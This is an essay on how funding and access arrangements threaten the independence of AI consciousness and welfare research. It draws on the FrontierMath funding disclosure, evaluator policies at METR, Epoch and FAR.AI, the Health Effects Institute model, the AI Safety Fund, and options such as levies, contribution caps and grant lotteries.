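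FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, explains in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges developers market rates for its services where practical, so that donors' money doesn't subsidise private companies. Developers can provide no more than 10% of its annual revenue. It keeps the right to publish insights that don't reveal confidential information, and has turned down contracts that restricted its rights. It may hold back a finding to prevent harm, for example until a developer has fixed a security flaw, but not to protect a company from its competitors.

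FAR.AI also admits that nondisclosure agreements often prevent it from discussing its tests of unreleased models. It promises never to sign anything that would limit what it can say about publicly available models. This is a sensible compromise, although an assessor may most want to discuss the welfare of an unreleased model. FAR.AI's publications also state whether paid consulting informed the research. A similar sentence in the Claude system cards would have answered the question about Eleos's pay.

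The 10% cap would be hard on a very small organisation. One with an annual budget of $1 million could earn only $100,000 a year from all developers together, which might not cover one substantial assessment. It would have to find donors to pay for the rest or do less work.

The Collective Intelligence Project, which works on giving the public a say in AI development, relies entirely on charitable donations and currently accepts no money from commercial partnerships or contracts. This policy is easier to check than a percentage, but it addresses only one of the six questions. The organisation still has partnerships with AI developers, and its conflict-of-interest statement doesn't cover who controls the results of joint work.

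METR doesn't take payment from developers for its evaluations either, although it has accepted free model access and computing credit. To its credit, METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Although OpenAI didn't pay METR, it had the kind of review right that reduced trust more than anything else in the survey by Barrios and colleagues.

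Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a closer arrangement, in which a METR team gets access similar to an employee's and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. The aim is to let outsiders learn nearly as much as the developer's own staff, which would remove the best argument for relying on staff alone.

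Operational independence is difficult to combine with that much access, because a team working from a company's internal records needs the company's cooperation every day. Anthropic also names Accenture as an evaluator, and Accenture has a business helping clients adopt Claude. Such an evaluator might have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic even if it owned no shares in the company. These arrangements concern the risks that models pose to people, but a welfare assessor could ask for the same access and promise of publication.

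Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks progress in AI, does paid work for AI developers. Its *Funders* lists projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, though it may omit engagements worth less than $30,000. Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants. When choosing partners, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence and can publish the work. It also commits to disclosing any research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry.

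Donors still provide most of its funding. One foundation, Coefficient Giving, gave about $48 million of the roughly $50 million in listed donations since 2022. An organisation that doesn't depend on developers can still depend heavily on a single donor.

Epoch AI also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. It argues that if AI advances quickly, the investments will gain value when its work matters most. This helps protect its research budget, but it could conflict with Anthropic's condition that evaluators own no shares in the company they evaluate. The page doesn't name the companies, so readers can't tell whether Epoch owns shares in any developer it works for.

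### The FrontierMath episode

Epoch learned the harm of late disclosure from FrontierMath, a benchmark of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems that it announced in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write and check the problems, and the best models of the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch added a note to its paper thanking OpenAI for supporting the benchmark only after that announcement.

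The following month, a user of the forum LessWrong complained that many of the mathematicians had not known about OpenAI's funding. OpenAI also had access to a large share of the problems and their solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, apologised and explained that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians sooner. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

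Nobody showed that OpenAI had broken this promise. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but it was a different version from the one OpenAI had tested in December and probably used less computing power. The secrecy caused the damage, because anyone who doubted the original score had to rely on a verbal promise from the company that had announced it, and mathematicians who might have refused to work for OpenAI had no chance to do so.

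After the complaints, Epoch AI explained that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and arranged to withhold the solutions to about 50 of them from OpenAI. If a model did much better on the other problems, that would suggest it had learned their answers. Epoch now lists OpenAI's funding of the benchmark and two more FrontierMath projects for the company in 2026, including an audit of the data. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, paid for a pilot of a newer version made up of unsolved problems.

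A shared test of AI welfare could have the same problem. Suppose a developer paid philosophers to write 300 prompts for detecting distress and then reported that its next model had passed. The philosophers would need to know who was paying before they agreed, and some of the prompts should stay hidden from the developer. Holding back the solutions, as Epoch did, would not be enough, because a welfare test has no answer key.

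### Dependence on access

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but a developer can influence an outside assessor without paying anything. The assessor needs the next model as well as this one, and only the developer can provide it before release. Suppose she expects six more releases and thinks she has a 90% chance of an invitation to assess each. If a harsh report would lower that chance to 60%, writing it would cost her almost two future assessments on average:

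6 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 1.8

The fear that a developer might drop her can affect what a researcher writes, even if the developer never threatens to and doesn't intend to. The pressure is greatest on a small organisation whose work depends on access. Eleos had four employees according to *Research Scientist*, a job advert on Built In, where it said it works "closely with leading AI labs". Such close relationships are useful for influencing developers and hard to give up.

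Developers can also influence the findings by choosing the assessors, even if no assessor changes her mind. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner showed in a 2017 model that a company can mislead a scientific community by funding researchers whose methods already tend to give favourable results. A developer could do the same by controlling access. If it preferred the results of interviews to those of tests of internal activity, it could keep inviting researchers who conduct interviews, all of whom would report their findings sincerely.

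Outside assessors have some advantages over employees. They can take other work, they usually have more control over how their findings reach the public, and they can embarrass a developer by announcing that it has shut them out. Such an announcement would probably be more effective from METR than from Eleos, because METR's tests are widely known. A friendly relationship with a developer isn't evidence of influence. At a roundtable hosted by NYU (2025), Fish presented Anthropic's tests of Claude 4, and Long and his colleague Rosie Campbell presented Eleos's. Both organisations warned against taking the model's apparent preferences at face value.

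A developer could reduce the dependence by promising at the outset to give an assessor access to its next several models, whatever the assessor writes about the first. It could also let an outside body choose the assessors, so that the developer would not know whom it was rewarding or punishing. Neither arrangement would be a large burden, but the promise would need to cover the same versions, time and internal data for each model. Otherwise the developer could keep its promise while giving a critic much less access, such as three days with a chatbot.

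Researchers can avoid asking for special access by waiting until a model is public, as Tagliabue and Dung could for their study of Claude's preferences. But researchers who wait lose the chance to influence the release, and they can't look inside a closed model. They also need an account, which the developer can suspend if they break its terms of use. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test their systems in good faith.

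Using models that anyone can download avoids the problem almost entirely, because the developer can't take back a copy that a researcher already has. The LessWrong study of compression and distress used one of these models and needed nobody's permission. But its findings about a small model may not apply to Claude, and most of the attention to models' possible welfare goes to large commercial ones.

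## Refusing developers' money and pooling independent funds

Separation lets a developer keep paying for research as long as the developer doesn't influence the findings. Researchers who don't think that is enough could refuse the developer's money, accept it only through a pooled fund, or find governments or charities to pay instead. In a pooled fund, a body that no contributor controls combines money from several sources and decides who gets it. A researcher can refuse money on her own, but a pooled fund needs an institution to run it, and replacing the money requires another willing funder.

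### Bans on tobacco and oil money

Harvard's school of public health stopped taking tobacco money in 2002 and its medical school followed in 2004, as did Johns Hopkins and Ohio State. Stanford and the University of California considered bans and rejected them, and most universities have none. Callender recounts this history in a draft paper, *When Is It Okay to Ban Research (Funding)?*, because universities are now having the same argument about oil and gas companies. More than 800 academics have signed a letter asking universities to refuse fossil-fuel money for climate research. The letter compares such funding to tobacco money for public health research (Common Dreams, 2022). Princeton has voted to cut ties with 90 fossil-fuel companies.

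Supporters of a ban on developers' money worry about the agenda effect, meaning funders' influence over which questions get studied. Peer reviewers can't prevent this because they look for flaws in the work itself. Even if a company never interfered with a scientist's results, her research may still help it distract people.

The main objection to refusing developers' money is that it could restrict academic freedom. Callender divides the freedom to do research into four choices: the topic, the method, the conclusions and whether to publish. A ban on one company's money doesn't directly restrict any of these, because the researcher can study the same thing with someone else's money. But if nobody else will pay, the ban ends the research. For more than twenty years, an American law kept federal money out of research on gun control and the harms of guns. Private funders sustained that research,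 and a ban on their money would have nearly ended it.

Callender still thinks universities may sometimes ban a funder. He adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon about a monarch who hires counsellors to find things out for him. The monarch would be irrational to push them towards particular answers, since he is paying for their honest opinions. In Callender's version, outside companies offer to pay some of the counsellors, and the monarch is tempted because he would get more reports. But if he learns that one company is using its counsellors to deceive him, he should turn down its money. Academic freedom protects universities' ability to produce reliable knowledge, so on this view it can't be a reason to take money that undermines that ability.

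Callender's test therefore concerns how a funder treats research. Warning signs include suppressing unwelcome results, ghostwriting papers, hiding payments behind nondisclosure agreements, threatening critics and paying for a lot of distracting work. The university has to decide whether deliberate deception is the best explanation of the whole pattern. The harm done by the company's products doesn't count, so a solar power company that behaved this way could also be banned.

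This partly answers Kumar's question about cutting ties with AI companies, because the test doesn't depend on whether they are as harmful as tobacco companies. OpenAI's contract for FrontierMath kept its funding secret for a while, which is one of the warning signs, but one such contract for a mathematics benchmark doesn't establish a pattern of deceit. There is no well-known case of a developer suppressing a finding about AI consciousness. A university that banned developers' money for this research today would be acting on suspicion, though any researcher is free to refuse it for their own reasons.

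If a ban covered only money, a developer could still influence researchers by lending them unreleased models. Extending the ban to model access would prevent anyone at the university from studying an unreleased model, and the academic-freedom objection would then be strongest.

### Special review at the University of California

In September 2007 the University of California's governing board, the Regents, rejected a ban on tobacco funding and chose extra review instead, the middle course Callender mentioned on Daily Nous. The decision came out of a dispute over James Enstrom, a UCLA researcher who took tobacco money. A federal judge in a racketeering case had cited his research and letters as evidence that the industry manipulated science, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco funding of research reviewed*. Enstrom said he was only pursuing the truth. When the Regents voted, university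 researchers had 23 active tobacco-funded grants worth $16 million, according to California Healthline's *UC Regents Reject Ban on Tobacco-Funded Research*.

A University of California researcher who wants tobacco money has to get approval before sending the company a proposal. A committee of at least three people with relevant expertise reviews the science and reports in writing to the chancellor, who runs the campus. The chancellor approves or rejects the request, and the university posts the decision online. The UC Office of the President's *Proposals to the Tobacco Industry* warns campuses to look out for subsidiaries whose names don't reveal a tobacco connection.

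Faculty members may not have wanted even this policy. The UC Academic Senate's *Implementation of RE-89* (2008) records "overwhelming opposition" to it from the faculty's assembly, although the Office of the President recalls the assembly supporting the resolution on which the Regents based it. Outside this exception, no part of the university may refuse a research award because of its source, so a philosophy department there could not vote to ban AI developers' money.

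Special review would be of limited use in AI consciousness research, because a scientific committee would probably approve a well-designed plan to interview a chatbot about its welfare and would have no particular reason to ask why the developer preferred interviews to tests of the model's internal activity. The committee could do more good by checking the contract for review rights and conditions on access. Callender also suggested reforming the committees that vet gifts, which matters because a gift to a research centre may come with no proposal to review. Posting the decisions online is the part most worth copying, since it creates a public list of who asked for industry money and what they wanted it for.

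### How the Health Effects Institute works

In the late 1970s, American carmakers and their regulator, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), needed research on exhaust fumes that both could trust. In 1980 they set up the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit in Boston. The EPA provides half of its core funds, according to EPA's *Grantee Research Project Results*, and the motor industry is the other core sponsor. The EPA's grant for 2015 to 2020 was $25 million, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019).

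The Health Effects Institute describes four steps that keep these sponsors away from the findings:

1. The head of the EPA and the main industry sponsors agree on who sits on the institute's board.
2. The board appoints a Research Committee without asking the sponsors, and this committee chooses studies by open competition.
3. A separate Review Committee, also appointed without the sponsors' approval, examines the finished studies.
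4. The institute publishes every result, favourable or not, together with the Review Committee's commentary.

Under this system, a carmaker can't pick a friendly scientist or suppress an unwelcome study. The people who choose a study also don't review it, because a committee naturally wants its choices to turn out well. Sponsors have a say in selecting people only at the first step, where each side can block the other.

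The institute's best-known achievement is its reanalysis of two large studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. The EPA relied heavily on these studies when it set new limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups demanded the raw data, some of which came from people who had been promised confidentiality. The researchers gave the data to HEI, and a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa reran the analyses. In 2000 the team reported that the original findings held up. This was a strong test of a pooled fund, because carmakers had helped to pay for a result that supported stricter pollution rules.

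It didn't satisfy everyone, and in 2013 the Republican majority on the House science committee subpoenaed the EPA for data from the same two studies. Congress had also asked questions about HEI much earlier, and *Air Quality Standards* (1986), a review by its watchdog, the GAO, examined the institute's structure, credibility and cost-effectiveness, and whether it had reduced disputes over the science. Much of the praise for HEI comes from the institute itself or from the EPA, its largest sponsor. Because both sides must accept the board, a scientist either side considers hostile is unlikely to get a seat.

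A newer branch of the institute studies the health effects of oil and gas production. Its funders include ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips and Halliburton as well as the EPA and a private foundation, according to HEI Energy's *Sponsors*. Pooling the money protects the findings, but it will not reassure people who want universities to refuse ExxonMobil's money, because the company still gets credit for paying.

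Something like HEI could work for AI consciousness, with two differences. HEI's Review Committee can check an analysis of death rates against the data, whereas reviewers of a philosophical argument could often only explain why they disagree, though that would still be worth publishing next to the paper. The more serious difference is that a fund paid for only by AI developers would have no sponsor with an opposing interest. HEI's two main sponsors wanted different things, because a finding that exhaust was harmful would help the EPA regulate and cost the carmakers money.

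### The AI Safety Fund

The nearest thing to HEI in the AI industry is the AI Safety Fund, which pays for research on the dangers of advanced models and how to test for them. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in October 2023 through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The initial funding of more than $10 million came from the companies and four charitable donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

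At first the Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, administered the AI Safety Fund independently, and an advisory committee gave guidance on sharing the results, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Grants could cover only models that companies had already deployed, so researchers did not have to ask for early access. But in June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

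The Forum is not independent of the contributors. Its member companies fund it through their fees and have representatives on its operating board, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*. Its members also include Amazon and Meta. No single developer controls the fund, but the developers jointly control the organisation that runs it. Rivalry between them may stop Google from steering a grant away from a study that would embarrass Google. But it offers no protection when all of them would dislike the same finding, and they might all dislike a finding that AI systems have interests their makers must respect.

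In December 2025 the fund announced more than $5 million for 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* mentions "a rigorous review process" but doesn't name the reviewers. The projects cover biological and cyber risks, monitoring of AI agents and similar subjects, and none concerns consciousness or welfare. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow, urgent safety problems. There is no sign of misconduct, and losing an administrator was bad luck. Still, the fund's independence depended on a contract with one outside organisation, whereas HEI's independence is part of its structure.

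The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a larger pool for research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The first round paid out £27 million to 60 projects, according to *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026). OpenAI committed about £5.6 million, equal to roughly a fifth of that, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also contributed. A similar publicly run pool for AI consciousness research would fit the HEI model better than the Forum's fund does, provided the government had no strong preference about the answer.

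### Who pays for AI consciousness research

Charities are the most visible outside funders of the field. In May 2025 Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, launched the Digital Sentience Consortium with The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025* describes this as the first large-scale funding call devoted to AI consciousness, sentience and moral status. Longview ran another round in 2026. Some of the money comes from effective-altruist philanthropy, which tries to direct donations where they do the most good.

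| Who pays | What for | Published amount |
|---|---|---|
| Longview, 2026 call | Projects on "digital minds" | Typically $50,000 to $2 million each |
| Longview, 2026 call | Research fellowships of one or two years | $55,000 to $150,000 a year each |
| Longview | Artificial Consciousness Initiative, University of Toronto | "Large", with no figure |
| Good Ventures | Research group at the London School of Economics | $5.3 million |
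| Astera Institute | Neuroscience of conscious experience and intelligence | More than $600 million planned over ten years |
| Anthropic | Early research for *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, and its own welfare staff | No figure |
| Conscium | Start-up money for PRISM, a partnership for research into sentient machines | No figure |

These amounts can't be added up because the Astera money is for research on brains, the London group will spend only part of its time on artificial minds, and the more than $50 million Longview directed in 2025 covered all its causes, including nuclear weapons. Public funding is harder to spot because agencies rarely announce programmes under this heading. One example is Japan's Kakenhi grant for *When AI Says It Feels*. Other large funders of AI research may leave the subject out. Humanity AI (2026), which announced $10 million in grants in September, lists education,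 work, and the humanities and arts as its themes, though philosophers might apply under the last of these.

Charitable funding also influences what people study. Longview Philanthropy requires applicants to show an interest in digital minds, and ideally to understand how the subject relates to catastrophic risks from AI (*Request for Proposals*, 2026). It is "less likely to fund purely theoretical philosophy of mind" that doesn't bear on practical or political questions. It prefers open-minded work to advocacy and asks for neglected perspectives, including religious ones. A philosopher who thinks the subject rests on a confusion could apply, but the funders have already decided that it deserves much more attention.

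Donors may also keep more control than HEI's sponsors do. Longview told applicants for its career fellowships that they could request extra resources, to be provided "at donors' discretion". Such discretion is normal in charity and probably harmless, but it would break HEI's rules.

Charitable money can have links to developers too. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for Good Ventures, and Eric Schmidt, a co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, also took part. A researcher who turns down Anthropic's money and takes a foundation's may therefore still depend on someone who has gained from Anthropic's success, though these investments don't show that any of the donors wants a particular answer about consciousness. Foundations could help by publishing their own and their donors' holdings in AI companies.

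Philosophers had a similar argument about foundations that favour free markets. Herzog, in *Private Money in Political Philosophy*, thinks such funders look for competent people who already hold convenient views, and rarely buy anyone's opinion. Because evidence seldom settles a debate in political philosophy, the favoured side can keep going as long as the money lasts. One commenter on her post imagined a philosopher who could write an excellent book on one topic or a good one on another. If a foundation offers a million-dollar prize for books on the second topic, she may write the good book. The foundation will count it as a success, and nobody will notice that a better book went unwritten. Another commenter pointed out that the committees awarding public money also have political views.

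### A levy on developers

A government could also make developers pay for research, an idea borrowed from other industries. Since 1989, California has spent part of a cigarette tax on research into tobacco-related disease through a programme run by the University of California. The university therefore distributes this compulsory tobacco money as well as reviewing requests for voluntary tobacco money. In Italy, the medicines agency has funded independent drug trials from a 5% levy on drug companies' promotional spending.

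A levy on developers to fund AI consciousness research could be very small. If developers had combined revenue of $100 billion a year, a rate of 0.01% would raise $10 million a year, about as much as the AI Safety Fund has received in total.

A company that pays a levy, rather than contributing voluntarily, can't threaten to stop paying because it dislikes a finding, and it gets no credit for generosity. But legislators would control the money. Those in a state that has already prohibited legal personhood for AI might not want to fund research on whether that was a mistake, and gun research shows how long a legislature can withhold money from a subject. An independent board like HEI's would help, but only if the law also guaranteed its income for several years.

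### When one contributor gives 70%

Suppose a fund for AI consciousness research has $10 million a year, $7 million of it from one developer. If votes are proportional to contributions, that developer can outvote all the other contributors combined, so pooling the money does not make the fund independent. Even if the developer has no vote, the fund's staff know that a grant which annoys it could cost them 70% of their budget, compared with 25% if four contributors paid equal shares.

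The fund could cap each contributor's share. If the others give an amount O and no one may provide more than a fraction c of the total, the most that the large contributor can give is:

O × c / (1 − c)

If the other donors give $3 million, a cap of one-half limits the developer to $3 million and the fund shrinks to $6 million. A cap of one-third shrinks it to $4.5 million. Strict caps therefore mean a good deal less research unless new donors contribute.

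Paying in advance would be cheaper. If the developer paid $35 million for five years and couldn't take it back, the staff would have little to fear until renewal approached. The fund could also ask for the next payment two years before the money ran out, so the developer would have to decide before seeing the last results.

However, a funder's percentage share can be a misleading measure of its influence. The EPA provides half of HEI's core funds, which would break many caps, but the other half comes from industry, which has the opposite interest. Four AI developers giving 25% each would meet almost any cap, even though all four might prefer the same answer. It would be safer to have a large contributor balanced by a real opponent, although it is hard to say who they would be in this field. Campaigners for and against AI rights might be suitable if they had the money.

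### When the reviewers all agree

A fund with dozens of small contributors can still produce a lopsided literature if its reviewers share one view of consciousness. For example, a fund might receive 100 equally good proposals and have enough money for 20. Sixty assume that the right kind of information processing is enough for consciousness, and forty assume that it takes a living body. Reviewers who all hold the first view might sincerely find those proposals more promising, and fund 18 of them and only 2 of the others. This could happen without any contributor interfering, and readers could not detect it from disclosure forms.

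Some funders now choose partly by lottery. In 2022 the British Academy, which funds humanities and social science research, began awarding its small grants by drawing at random from the applications that met its standard. In the imaginary fund, a draw from all 100 proposals would on average pick 12 of the first kind and 8 of the second. But reviewers normally decide which proposals are good enough to enter. If they let through 50 of the first kind and 10 of the second, the draw would on average pick about 17 and 3, hardly better than before. A lottery is good at preventing favouritism between proposals that have passed review, including favours to a contributor's friends. It can't help a proposal that the reviewers rejected, or one that nobody wrote because the call for proposals seemed unwelcoming.

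Mixed panels deal with the bias more directly, since someone who thinks consciousness requires life would sit beside someone who doesn't. But if the fund simply averages their scores, a bold proposal can lose to a dull one. If three of five reviewers give the bold proposal 10 out of 10 and the other two, who reject its theory, give it 2, it averages 6.8 and loses to a dull proposal that everyone gives 7. To avoid this, the fund could let each reviewer choose one proposal to support outright, whatever the others think. Panel members would still need to declare their ties to developers, because reviewers who hold different theories of consciousness could all be consultants to the same company.

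A quota would guarantee some money to each rival theory, but someone would have to decide which theories count. The research organisation Rethink Priorities' Digital Consciousness Model scores AI systems against 13 theories, according to the Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution*. The AI Safety Fund made 11 grants in its last round, so a fund of that size couldn't give one to each theory. It could group the theories, but people might then disagree about the groups. Quotas also give applicants a reason to relabel their work, and the fund would have to support a weak proposal if it received nothing better for a theory that year.

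A quota for theories would leave out sceptics such as Schwitzgebel and studies of how chatbots affect lonely users. A fund could keep a share of its money for proposals outside every category and let a separate panel award it, preferably one with members who don't work on consciousness.
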